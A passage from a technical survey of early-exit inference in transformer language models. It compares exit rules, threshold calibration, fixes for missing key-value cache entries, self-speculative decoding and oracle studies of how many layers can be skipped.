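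Zhou and colleagues argue that patience can even improve accuracy. Suppose there are two labels and $n$ classifiers, the intermediate classifiers are each wrong with probability $q$, and the final one is wrong with probability $p$. Their condition for an improvement is

$$n - t < \Big(\frac{1}{2q}\Big)^{t}\,\frac{p}{q} - p .$$

For $n = 12$, $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.1$, the condition holds once the patience is at least 4. But the proof multiplies the classifiers' error probabilities, which assumes that their mistakes are independent. This is implausible because each layer builds on the one before. Xin and colleagues found that predictions from different layers were usually highly correlated, and they saw no significant improvement from combining several layers at each exit. If a misleading phrase causes seven layers to make the same mistake, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one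 layer's answer.

Neighbouring classifiers don't always make the same mistakes, though. When Zhou and colleagues altered sentences to make the models misclassify them, accuracy on one inference dataset fell from about 90% to 5.5% for ordinary ALBERT, 9.2% with exits based on top probability, and 19.3% with exits based on patience.

Another rule stops when the cosine similarity of $h_\ell$ and $h_{\ell-1}$ exceeds a threshold. It needs no classifier, so it takes very little computation. But Kaplan's results for this similarity, described earlier, were poor, and Schuster and colleagues found that the rule often did worse than running the same number of layers for every token.

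### Learning when to stop

A designer can also train the exit rule. Elbayad and colleagues added a unit that computes a stopping score after each layer of their translation model:

$$\chi_\ell = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h_\ell + b).$$

The model stops at the first layer where the score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. In training, $\chi_\ell$ is the probability of stopping at layer $\ell$ once the model has got that far, so the probability of exiting exactly there is

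$$q(\ell) = \chi_\ell \prod_{k<\ell} (1 - \chi_k).$$

Training pushes this distribution towards a target layer. In the version that worked best on German-to-English translation, each layer scores 1 if its top token matches the reference and 0 if not, minus 0.1 for each layer used, and the target is the layer with the highest score. This is the earliest layer with the right token, or layer 1 if no layer has it. The unit therefore learns to stop early both on easy tokens and on those the model would get wrong anyway.

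Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a layer's top token matches the full model's. An early exit that gives a different token counts as a failure even when the full model's token is wrong. They froze the rest of the model while training this classifier, whereas Elbayad and colleagues let the stopping loss change the whole model.

The decision can also come before most of the layers have run. Elbayad and colleagues tested a classifier that runs after the first layer and chooses the exit, but it gave a worse balance of speed and quality than deciding after every layer. In *Faster Depth-Adaptive Transformers*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020) remove the stopping unit because they consider it hard to train without direct examples of the right depth. They estimate in advance how hard each word is, for example from its mutual information with the labels, and report speeding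 up text classification by up to seven times at high accuracy. A depth fixed in advance can't respond to an ambiguity that appears only when later layers combine the words.

*TIDE* adds small networks called routers to a trained language model. It records the residual stream at every fourth layer for 2,000 Wikipedia texts and labels a token as converged at a layer if the cosine similarity between its vector there and its final-layer vector exceeds 0.98. A router at each of these layers learns to predict the label from that layer's vector alone. Training takes under three minutes. When the model generates text, the output comes from the earliest of these layers whose router score is above a threshold.

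However, the model still runs every layer, since later tokens need the resulting states. The routers only choose afterwards which layer's vector to decode, so the reported speedups can't come from skipped layers. *TIDE* attributes the speedups to avoiding a final normalization and to faster code for the routers. On a 32-layer version of DeepSeek-R1, 306 of 322 prompt tokens exited at checkpoint 31, and the other 16 at checkpoint 11. Skipping the layers after each exit would have saved only 3% of the layer computations if the numbering starts at zero, or 6% if it starts at one.

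The algorithm published in *TIDE* suggests that layer numbering starts at zero, which would make checkpoint 31 the final layer. That would explain why all 339,853 tokens used to train the routers counted as converged there, because a vector's similarity to itself is always 1. *TIDE* calls this layer the penultimate checkpoint, but if the numbering starts at zero, most of its early exits happen after every layer has run.

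### Skipping a layer and returning

With all these rules, a token that exits gets no further processing. Mixture-of-Depths, a design that Raposo and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a token skip a layer in the middle of the network and return at a later one. A router at the layer picks which tokens to process. In simplified form,

$$h_\ell = \begin{cases} h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) & \text{if the router picks the token,} \\ h_{\ell-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

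One token might go through layers 1, 2, 4 and 7, and its neighbour through 1, 3, 4 and 8. Both use four layers, so the number of layers used no longer shows where a token stopped. The router only has to pick the tokens that would benefit most from a given layer, not determine whether a prediction has settled. Unlike *TIDE*'s routers, it has to be trained along with the model.

If each layer always processes the same number of tokens, the amount of computation is known in advance, unlike with an exit rule. But to pick the highest-scoring tokens in a text, the router has to compare each token with later ones. Those don't exist yet when the model is generating text, so the router needs some way to judge each token by itself.

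Bae examines two ways of routing tokens through a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. The router either selects which tokens to process in each pass or assigns each token a number of passes. This model also learns its routing during pretraining.

### Comparing the rules fairly

Exit rules are hard to compare, as Zhou and colleagues' main results for ALBERT show. The speedups are averages over several tasks, and the other columns give accuracy in percent.

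| Exit rule | Speedup | Does one sentence follow from another? | Is a film review positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ALBERT) | 1.00 | 84.6 | 92.8 |
| Entropy | 1.88 | 81.7 | 91.6 |
| Top probability | 1.95 | 81.5 | 91.7 |
| Patience of 6 | 1.57 | 85.1 | 93.0 |

Patience is the most accurate rule, but it also saves the least time, so we can't tell from the table whether it is better. Zhou and colleagues therefore also plotted accuracy against speedup for these two tasks, which is a fairer comparison. Patience was still more accurate at the same speedup. All three rules used the same kind of exit classifiers at the same layers.

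When Zhou and colleagues compare patience with DeeBERT on BERT, the speedups are nearly equal, at 1.62 for patience and 1.59 for DeeBERT, and patience is more accurate on the sentence task (83.6% against 80.7%). But DeeBERT freezes BERT's layers while it trains the intermediate exits, whereas Zhou and colleagues train the layers and exits together, so some of the difference in accuracy may be due to the training. The gain over ordinary ALBERT may also come partly from training, because ordinary ALBERT didn't have the exit losses. Running the same trained network with and without the rule would show how much of the gain comes from the rule.

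Zhou and colleagues suggest combining patience with confidence. *DE³-BERT* (2024) lists a later system, PCEE-BERT, as a hybrid of this kind.

An exit rule should also beat a model that stops every token at the same layer. In Elbayad and colleagues' German–English experiments, a model trained with an exit at every layer matched a standard six-layer model when it always stopped after layer 3, so skipping half the layers required no decisions about individual tokens. The learned rule reduced the average further, to 1.42 layers, at similar quality. At an average of about two layers, it scored 35.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 34.35 for always stopping after layer 2. This 0.65-point difference measures the rule's contribution better than the total 76% reduction in layers does.

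Simple confidence rules also do well in these comparisons. On the much larger English–French dataset, stopping once the top probability was high enough matched the standard model's quality with about 2.5 of six layers on average, while the best learned rule needed 2.4. The learned rule's advantage is clearer when the comparison includes the computation needed to get the probabilities at each layer.

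### Choosing the threshold

Most of these rules leave a threshold for the designer to choose. The designer usually runs held-out examples through the whole model, records what each exit would have returned, and picks the lowest threshold at which the exits agree with the full model often enough. In the invented example below, a model with eight layers and a single exit after layer 4 processes ten held-out tokens, sorted by the top probability at the exit. The last two columns show what happens if the threshold equals the probability in that row.

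| Top probability | Same token as full model? | Agreement, all ten tokens | Agreement, exited tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 0.91 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 0.88 | no | 90% | 75% |
| 0.82 | yes | 90% | 80% |
| 0.77 | yes | 90% | 83% |
| 0.70 | yes | 90% | 86% |
| 0.61 | no | 80% | 75% |
| 0.52 | yes | 80% | 78% |
| 0.40 | no | 70% | 70% |

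Tokens that don't exit early run through every layer, so their predictions match the full model's. At a threshold of 0.70, seven of the ten tokens exit early and one of them gets a different prediction than the full model would give, so agreement is 90%. At 0.61, another token exits with a different prediction and agreement drops to 80%. The lowest listed threshold that gives 90% agreement is therefore 0.70, where the average token uses 5.2 layers.

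Reaching 90% agreement among the tokens that exit would require a threshold of 0.91. Only three tokens would then exit, and the average would rise to 6.8 layers. Anyone reporting "90% agreement" should specify which tokens they counted.

Ten tokens are far too few to choose a threshold reliably. If the true agreement at some threshold were 90%, all ten tokens would still agree about 35% of the time. Trying many thresholds makes the problem worse, because one of them may look good by luck. Agreement on individual tokens is also an imperfect measure of what users care about. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "the concert was long and wonderful" instead of "wonderful and long", which changes the token after "was" but keeps the same meaning.

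### A guarantee for the whole output

CALM, Schuster and colleagues' system, addresses these problems by calibrating the threshold on complete outputs. The designer chooses a distance $D$ between two texts, scaled from 0 to 1, and a tolerance $\delta$. For summaries, $D$ is 1 minus the ROUGE-L overlap between them. The calibration then guarantees

$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[D(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{full}})\big] \le \delta\Big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

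where $Y_{\text{early}}$ and $Y_{\text{full}}$ are the outputs with and without early exits. The experiments set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05.

To find a valid threshold, the system starts with a high one and tests lower ones in order. For each threshold $\lambda$, it computes the average distance $\hat{E}(\lambda)$ over $n$ calibration prompts. It then asks how surprising so low an average would be if the true distance exceeded the tolerance. A simple bound on this probability is

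$$p(\lambda) = \exp\!\big(-2n\,\max(0,\ \delta - \hat{E}(\lambda))^2\big).$$

If $p(\lambda)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the threshold passes and the system tests the next lower one. Otherwise, the search stops and returns the last threshold that passed. Testing many thresholds doesn't increase the chance of accepting a bad one, because the order is fixed and the search stops at the first failure.

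Suppose there are 600 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, and the average distances at thresholds of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07. The bounds are then 0.0005, 0.013, 0.0498 and 0.34, so the system chooses 0.7. The average distance at 0.6 is also below the tolerance, but not by enough to rule out chance. In practice, Schuster and colleagues use a tighter bound, which can accept lower thresholds with the same data.

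The guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so an individual summary can still differ greatly from the full model's. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. The 95% refers to the random choice of calibration prompts, not the share of outputs that are good. The guarantee only limits how far outputs differ from the full model's, so it doesn't cover whether either text is correct.

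A second version compares both outputs with reference answers and limits how much worse the early-exit output may be on average. This version needs calibration prompts with reference answers, while the first needs only the prompts.

Schuster and colleagues also let the threshold fall during generation. They replaced a single token in a summary and let the full model write the rest, and found that earlier replacements changed the summary more. CALM is therefore stricter at the start of an output. At position $t$ of at most $N$ tokens, the threshold is

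$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, the value used for most of the summarization and translation tests, it falls from 0.82 at the start to 0.73 halfway through and 0.72 at the end. This also gives finer control than a constant threshold, for which a slight reduction could lower similarity to the full model's output by more than ten points.

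If no threshold passes, the calibration falls back on $\lambda = 1$, which is supposed to mean using the full model. But with $\tau = 4$, the formula lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.90, so some tokens could still exit early. To keep the guarantee, an implementation has to switch exits off completely in this case.

CALM was tested on summarizing news, translating English to French and answering questions about a paragraph. The model uses eight layers to generate its output. The table gives the average number of these layers used per token and, in brackets, the estimated speedup of the whole model, for a tolerance of 0.25 relative to the full model's output.

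| Confidence measure | Summarization | Translation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between top two tokens | 2.62 (2.57×) | 1.76 (2.83×) | 1.03 (1.88×) |
| Similarity of successive layers | 7.97 (1.01×) | 2.84 (1.55×) | 2.00 (1.68×) |
| Trained classifier | 4.51 (2.04×) | 2.97 (2.00×) | 1.37 (1.11×) |

Stopping based on the margin uses the fewest layers on every task. The speedup is smaller for question answering because the answers average only five tokens, so the model spends most of its time reading the paragraph.

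A tolerance of 0.25 is fairly loose, since it allows the average ROUGE-L overlap with the full model's summaries to fall to 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.1, the margin rule uses 5.73 layers for summarization and the speedup falls to 1.41. The trained classifier then uses 7.16 layers but is just as fast, because it takes less computation. When summaries are instead measured against reference summaries, with a tolerance of 0.05, the margin rule uses only 1.73 layers and the speedup is 3.53. Many different summaries can score about equally well against a reference, so this standard allows much earlier exits.

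The oracle exit averages 1.53 layers for summarization, about 1.3 for translation and about 1.2 for question answering. Much of the remaining computation therefore comes from the difficulty of detecting when it is safe to stop.

### When the inputs change

A threshold calibrated on news articles may not suit legal documents, and CALM's guarantee no longer applies if the kind of prompt changes. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) proposes adjusting the threshold while the system runs. It also argues that exit classifiers are often confident about wrong labels, so it trains a second network to score how reliable each prediction is. The model stops at the first layer where confidence times reliability reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the model continues when confidence is 0.95 and reliability is 0.6 (a product of 0.57), but exits when they are 0.85 and 0.9 (about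 0.77).

To choose the threshold, their system, UAT, treats each candidate as an arm of a slot machine with an unknown payout. For an input that exits at layer $i$ with confidence $C_i$ and reliability $g_i$, the reward is

$$r = C_i\, g_i - \mu i,$$

where $\mu$ is a cost per layer. UAT tries every threshold once. It then favours those with high average rewards, plus a bonus for thresholds it has rarely tried, so that it keeps exploring. Across classification, text generation and tasks that combine images with text, Bajpai and Hanawal report speedups of 1.70 to 2.10 with a loss of under 2% relative to the full model.

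UAT needs no correct answers while it runs, but its reliability scores limit how well it can adapt. The reliability network learns from labelled training data, so new kinds of input could make its scores wrong, just as they do for the exit classifiers. Training rewards high scores on predictions with a low loss and requires a set share of predictions to count as reliable, but the scores aren't true probabilities, so predictions with a score of 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time. The bound on UAT's risk is therefore less direct than CALM's, which uses measured differences between outputs.

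A system could also check whether its calibrated threshold still works on new inputs by running a random sample of them through all the layers and comparing the outputs with those from the early exits. This requires no labels if the goal is to match the full model's output, and checking one input in twenty would lose only about a twentieth of the computation saved.

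## What happens to later tokens when one token skips layers?

Attention in each layer uses the keys and values that the layer computed for earlier tokens. When a token exits early, the layers it skipped have no keys and values for it, so later tokens can't attend to it in those layers. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, call this the "KV Cache Absence" problem and consider it the main reason skipping layers saves so little time in practice.

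### The key-value cache

Write $h_{s,i}$ for the residual stream of token $s$ after layer $i$. Leaving out normalization, layer $i$ computes a key and a value for each token from the output of the layer below:

$$k_{s,i} = W_{K,i}\,h_{s,i-1}, \qquad v_{s,i} = W_{V,i}\,h_{s,i-1}.$$

The current token $t$ has a query $q_{t,i}$, and attention returns a weighted average of the values, with more weight on tokens whose keys match the query:

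$$\sum_{s \le t} a_s\, v_{s,i}, \qquad a_s \propto \exp\!\big(q_{t,i}\cdot k_{s,i}/\sqrt{d}\,\big),$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

Suppose a 28-layer model reads "The capital of", predicts "France" from layer 14, and then runs all its layers on "France" to predict the next word. The cache then looks like this:

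| Token being read | Layers 1 to 14 | Layers 15 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | stored | stored |
| "capital" | stored | stored |
| "of" (exits after layer 14) | stored | missing |
| "France" | stored | needs the entries for "of" |

The missing entries belong to "of", because the model was processing that token when it exited. If "France" also exited after layer 14, the gap wouldn't matter, since no token would use the upper layers. One older system, SkipDecode, relies on this by never letting a token go deeper than the tokens before it. But this means a hard word late in the text can't use more layers than the easy words before it.

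Another option is to hide the token from attention wherever its entries are missing. The weight that "of" would have received then goes to other tokens, and quality drops. When Shen and Zou compared repairs on a small Llama model at similar accuracy, hiding tokens required running more layers than any other repair. *CHASE* (2026) instead adapts looped state-space models to the gaps, or "cache holes". These models apply the same layers repeatedly and keep a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier token.

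### Reusing the exit state

The most common repair, state copying, treats the residual stream at the exit as if it were the output of every later layer. In the example,

$$k_{s,i} \approx W_{K,i}\,h_{s,14}, \qquad v_{s,i} \approx W_{V,i}\,h_{s,14} \qquad \text{for } i = 15, \dots, 28.$$

The entries for layer 15 are exact, because that layer would have received $h_{s,14}$ anyway, but the others are approximations. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) uses a version of this repair in models that control robots. Each skipped layer still has to run a normalization, the two multiplications, and a rotation that encodes the token's position in its key, but not the rest of the attention computation or the feed-forward network.

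Schuster and colleagues found that copying a token's state to the layers it skipped works well in their eight-layer summarizer. Their oracle exit, which almost matched the full model, used copied states. Even when every earlier token was represented only by its state after the first layer, the ROUGE-L score was 38.31. But when they copied the keys and values instead of the states, it fell to 23.02. Each layer has its own query and key matrices, so a key from one layer probably won't match a query from another.

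The good result doesn't hold for all models. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (Bae, Ko and colleagues, 2023) repeated the oracle experiment with larger models and longer summaries. The last column gives the cosine similarity between a token's state at the exit and at the final layer.

| Texts to summarize | Model | Full model | Oracle exit | Similarity |
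|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats (SAMSum) | T5-small | 44.84 | 44.17 | 0.913 |
| Chats (SAMSum) | T5-large | 48.82 | 47.58 | 0.809 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | T5-small | 37.82 | 37.60 | 0.902 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | T5-large | 41.15 | 40.15 | 0.792 |
| Sets of news articles (Multi-News) | LongT5-base | 37.62 | 29.63 | 0.724 |
| Patents (BIGPATENT) | LongT5-base | 49.68 | 44.99 | 0.686 |

The loss is larger for T5-large than for T5-small, and much larger on the two datasets with long summaries. The results on those two datasets also come from a different model, so the table can't show how much of the loss is due to length.

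### Layers that only later tokens need

In this experiment, each token exits only where its prediction already matches the last layer's. The exits therefore can't introduce a wrong token directly, and any loss in quality has to come from the copied states. So a layer that isn't needed for a token's own prediction may still be needed to predict later tokens.

Suppose a model reads "Marie Curie was born in". After "Curie", "was" is easy to predict, and an early layer might already predict it. Later layers could still be adding facts about Curie to the residual stream at "Curie". Those facts wouldn't change the prediction of "was", but the model might use them after "in" to predict "Warsaw". The similarities in the table fit this explanation, since two states can give the same top token and still differ considerably.

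Some of the loss may occur because the copied state is in a form that the upper layers' matrices can't use. These matrices normally receive states from the layer just below, and a state from much lower down may not suit them, as happens with the logit lens. Fitting a small map for each skipped layer, like a tuned lens for the cache, would help distinguish this problem from missing information. The oracle also exits at the first match, which may be temporary, so copying a state from the settling layer instead might reduce the loss.

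Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer has little effect on later tokens, which is compatible with this if the layers that later tokens need are mostly in the first half of the network. Schuster and colleagues' oracle mostly exited well before the halfway point. If Bae and colleagues' oracle did too, exiting halfway may be much safer for later tokens than their table suggests.

### Finishing the skipped layers later

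Bae and colleagues replace the copied states with exact ones by postponing the upper layers instead of skipping them. Their system has two exits, one after a fixed number of early layers and one at the end. When a token takes the early exit, the system saves that token's state. Once a token needs the full network, the system runs the upper layers on that token and all the saved ones together, which fills in their cache entries.

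In a 28-layer model with an exit after layer 14, suppose five tokens exit early and the sixth doesn't. The model runs the lower layers six times, once per token, and the upper layers once for all six. That makes 98 layer steps in sequence instead of 168. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, because every token still goes through every layer. The method saves time because a processor can handle several tokens in one step almost as quickly as one. Kaplan explains that when a model serves a single user, it spends most of the time moving its parameters into fast memory, and a batch of tokens needs only one transfer.

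To measure the effect of the repair, Bae and colleagues ran the same two-exit network with copied states and with postponed layers, at several confidence thresholds for exiting. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

| Dataset | Repair | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | Copied states | 46.35 | 43.92 | 41.27 |
| SAMSum | Postponed layers | 48.89 | 48.65 | 45.27 |
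| Multi-News | Copied states | 38.43 | 36.55 | 29.34 |
| Multi-News | Postponed layers | 39.16 | 38.78 | 33.98 |

Postponing the layers was better at every threshold. Output quality can still drop at low thresholds, because an early exit can choose a wrong token, and the later pass fills in the cache without changing the text. Bae and colleagues also tried going back to correct such tokens. On SAMSum at a threshold of 0.3, this raised the score from 47.60 to 48.31 but reduced the speedup from 1.80 to 1.50.

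Copying states also takes time. Early exiting was slower than the full model on four of six tasks when the model could exit at every layer, copied states for the skipped layers, and used thresholds that kept 99% of the full model's quality. Computing confidence at each layer took much of that time. The two-exit system was 1.07 to 2.76 times as fast as its full model at about the same quality.

Shen and Zou, however, found that recomputing missing entries saved little time on long outputs without special scheduling. In their comparison, tokens could exit at many different layers, so postponed tokens stopped at different depths. This presumably made them harder to process together than if they had all stopped at the same exit.

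Xie, Li and Kang (2026), in *FlexEE*, also save the exit state and process it alongside a later token that goes deeper. They target models too large for the processor's own memory, where the system has to fetch some layers from elsewhere. Copying states still requires the upper layers' weights, so it doesn't avoid this fetching. For Llama2-7B, they report speedups of up to 1.27x when all the weights fit in memory and up to 3.16x when half of them don't.

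A model's design can also prevent the problem. In one version of the repeated-layer model in Bae's later dissertation, each token stores its keys and values during the first pass through the layers, and later passes reuse them. Every token completes the first pass, so no keys or values are missing.

### Cheaper copies of the skipped layers

*River-LLM* sends an exiting token through compressed copies of the remaining layers. The copies store each weight in 4 bits and run about 2.4 times as fast as the originals. Each copy writes its keys and values in the cache where the original layer would have written them. After the last copy, the model's usual unembedding produces the next token. Making the copies takes about a minute and requires no training.

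The cached keys and values stay close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity above 0.97, but small errors build up over successive copies. The exit rule therefore uses the similarity between a layer's input and output to predict this error, and lets a token exit when the similarity is high enough. Kaplan found this similarity useless for judging whether an early token is acceptable, but in the first layer of a small Llama model it had a correlation of 0.55 with the accuracy of the final layer's cached values.

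Shen and Zou give speedups of 1.71 to 2.16 in their conclusion, but two of their twelve results are lower, at 1.53 and 1.61, both for the model Phi4-mini. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with the speedup in brackets.

| Model | Original | All layers in 4 bits | *River-LLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 25.1 (2.31×) | 29.3 (2.16×) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2 | 69.8 (1.88×) | 74.4 (1.78×) |
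| Phi4-mini | 82.1 | 75.9 (1.92×) | 81.0 (1.61×) |
| Ministral3 8B | 84.5 | 84.1 (1.86×) | 84.3 (1.77×) |

Compressing the whole model (middle column) is faster than *River-LLM* in every row, so the speedup comes from the compression. The original layers that run first improve accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B exits after about three of its 32 layers on average, so most of the computation for each token happens in the copies. With a better compression method, *River-LLM*'s advantage on this model shrinks to 1.1 points (77.3% against 76.2%).

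*River-LLM* is a practical way to keep the cache complete, but its results don't show that a token can do without the upper layers, because every token still passes through a version of them. The speedups are also for one request at a time. In a batch, the rule allows an exit only when every request meets the threshold.

### Drafting with early layers and checking with all of them

Self-speculative decoding uses early exits only to propose tokens. In *speculative decoding*, a small model normally drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. In the self-speculative version, the early layers of a single model draft the tokens. *LayerSkip* (2024) combines this method with special training.

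Suppose a 28-layer model drafts four tokens, each from layer 7. It then runs the other 21 layers on all four positions at once, reusing the states and cache entries from the draft, to get the full model's prediction at each position. If these predictions match the first two draft tokens but not the third, the model keeps the first two, replaces the third with the full model's prediction, and discards the fourth. It then starts a new draft.

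If the full model always picks its most likely token, the output is the same as without drafting. When it samples at random, the system needs a more careful test. Let $q(v)$ be the draft's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ the full model's. The system accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(v)/q(v))$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(v)-q(v))$. The total probability of writing $v$ is then

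$$\min\big(p(v), q(v)\big) + \max\big(0,\, p(v)-q(v)\big) = p(v),$$

exactly as in the full model, apart from rounding errors in the computation. The cache is complete as well, because every accepted token has been through all the layers and the system discards the entries of rejected ones.

The speedup depends on how often the full model accepts the drafted tokens. In the example, one round takes $4 \times 7 + 21 = 49$ layer steps and produces three tokens, which would normally take 84 steps. If the full model rejects the first drafted token, the round produces only one token, which would normally take 28 steps. With a fixed acceptance probability $\alpha$, a round produces $1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \alpha^3$ tokens on average. Ignoring the unembedding and other overheads, the speedup is about 1.69 for $\alpha = 0.8$ and 1.07 for $\alpha = 0.5$, and at 0.4 the method is slower than ordinary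 generation. *Pipeline Parallelism is All You Need for Optimized Early-Exit Based Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025) shows a case in which the full model rejects most of the tokens in four-token drafts.

*HiSpec* (2025) reduces this waste by using a middle layer to reject bad drafts early. Drafts that pass must still go through the full check before they are accepted. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a model that applies the same layers repeatedly, drafts with one pass and checks with four. Its reported throughput is 1.37 to 1.71 times that of ordinary four-pass generation, but complete requests, which include reading the prompt, were only 1.11 to 1.53 times as fast.

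In self-speculative decoding, as with postponed layers, every output token uses the whole network, and rejected drafts add computation. A speedup from this method shows that early layers often predict the right token, but not that the model could have skipped the later layers.

### When every token exits halfway

An early exit can also affect later tokens through the text, since a wrong token becomes part of the context for everything after it. In September 2026, Kaplan reported results for a 24-layer model that predicted every token from layer 12 through a fitted readout, with no confidence test and no fallback to the full network. Its text had a perplexity of 178 when scored by the unmodified model, compared with 1.70 for ordinary output, and stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens.

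Missing cache entries can't explain this failure, because if every token leaves at layer 12, no later token uses the entries above that layer. Kaplan attributes the failure to accumulated errors. If 70% of early tokens are acceptable and the errors are independent, the chance of eight acceptable tokens in a row is 6%. The readout was also fitted to text from the full model, so it becomes less reliable once the output drifts away from such text, which causes more errors.

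To test this explanation, Kaplan refitted the readout on 2,494 positions from the drifted text, using the full model's choice at each position as the target. Perplexity fell from 178 to 16.0, but the text still lost coherence after about nine tokens. He concludes that the failure is structural and doesn't come only from fitting the readout to the wrong kind of text. This seems likely, although further rounds of refitting might have helped more. The lower perplexity is also weak evidence that the text improved, because repetitive text can be easy to predict.

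Running the full network at regular intervals helped, but less than running it when confidence was low. At half the full model's computation, perplexity was 14.4 with the fixed schedule and 3.2 with the confidence test. The test can still fail if its threshold is too low. When a 7-billion-parameter model extracted facts from short passages, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.7 raised perplexity from 4.23 to 17.34, and the text again stayed coherent for a median of eight tokens.

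Kaplan also mentions unpublished measurements in which errors in reconstructed cache entries accumulate over long responses. Occasionally running the most recent tokens through the full network makes their entries exact again and, he writes, recovers much of the lost quality. This recomputation can't remove a wrong token the model has already written.

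## How many layers can be skipped before answers change?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how many layers can be skipped. In March, Wei, Du and colleagues found in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* that recent language models can skip almost no layers without losing accuracy, even with an oracle exit. In September, Kaplan reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could write 96% of the tokens in its answers to arithmetic problems from its middle layer, but only 8% of the tokens in Chinese explanations.

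### An oracle that skips very little

Wei and colleagues apply the model's own unembedding after every layer, without any training. They measure the cosine similarity between each layer's scores for the whole vocabulary and the final layer's scores. Their oracle exits at the first layer where the similarity reaches a threshold and outputs that layer's top token. Every layer still runs on the whole text at each step, so no keys or values are missing.

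The exit threshold for each model and benchmark was chosen to skip the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five points. The tests used 100 questions from MMLU and 100 from GSM8K. Accuracy is given in percent, first without early exits and then with them.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41 → 38 | 4.69% | 21 → 17 | 2.13% |
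| Llama3-8B | 54 → 52 | 0.18% | 37 → 33 | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76 → 73 | 0.32% | 85 → 82 | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24 → 24 | 0.00% | 53 → 53 | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 → 39 | 0.10% | 54 → 51 | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74 → 69 | 7.26% | 61 → 57 | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues label these figures "%" and define the ratio as the share of layers skipped. Llama2-7B therefore skips about 1.5 of its 32 layers per token on MMLU, and Llama3-8B skips one layer for every 17 tokens. The percentages are so small that the unit might be a mistake, but even if the figures were numbers of layers, the Llama 3, Llama 4 and Qwen models would all skip less than one layer per token.

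The comparison with Llama 2 isn't quite fair, because the allowed loss of five points is a larger share of a weak model's score than of a strong one's. On GSM8K, it is almost a quarter of Llama2-7B's correct answers, but only about one in 17 of Llama4-Scout's. Qwen2-7B's score on MMLU is no better than guessing among four options, so we can learn little about early exits from that result.

These results limit what early exits can save only when a single similarity threshold chooses the exits, although Wei and colleagues describe them as a general upper bound. Their oracle can stop at a layer whose top token is wrong, or continue past one whose top token is right because the other scores still differ too much. An oracle that stopped each token at its settling layer would never change the output as long as the cache was complete. Hu's settling layers, also measured with an untrained readout,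 suggest that such an oracle could skip layers holding 7% to 24% of the parameters in five models. One of these models is Qwen3-8B, which skips at most 0.62% of its layers in the table. The prompts were different and some of the text Hu studied was repetitive, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### A score for whole models

Wei and colleagues also calculate an "early-exit adaptability score" for each model. An exit after layer $\ell$ of $L$ gets credit both for the share of layers it skips and for the similarity of its scores to the final ones:

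$$A_\ell = \tilde{S}_\ell^{\,\alpha}\,\Big(\frac{L-\ell}{L}\Big)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{EAS} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} A_\ell .$$

Here $\tilde{S}_\ell$ is the cosine similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between similarity and savings. Wei and colleagues don't state their value of $\alpha$. If it is 0.5 and the rescaling maps a cosine of 0 to 0.5, an exit after layer 16 of a 32-layer model with a cosine of 0.6 scores $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.63$. An exit after layer 28 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.34.

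On the same assumptions, a model whose intermediate scores had no similarity to the final ones would still get 0.47, and a model with perfect similarity at every layer would get 0.67. Llama2-7B gets 0.52 and Llama3-8B gets 0.46. These values predict the oracle's savings only roughly. Qwen3-8B gets 0.51, almost the same as Llama2-7B, but skips far fewer layers.

The "diminishing returns" in the paper's title fit some model families better than others. Scores fell from Llama 2 to Llama 3 but rose from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. One of the newer models, gpt-oss-20B, has the highest of the 19 scores, 0.59.

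Larger models usually scored higher within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families, possibly because they have more redundant layers. Wei and colleagues also conclude that dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, suit early exits better than mixture-of-experts models and state-space models. Each layer in a mixture of experts has many feed-forward networks but uses only a few of them per token, while a state-space model uses a running summary instead of attention. But Wei and colleagues compare only one model of each design, and gpt-oss-20B is itself a mixture of experts.

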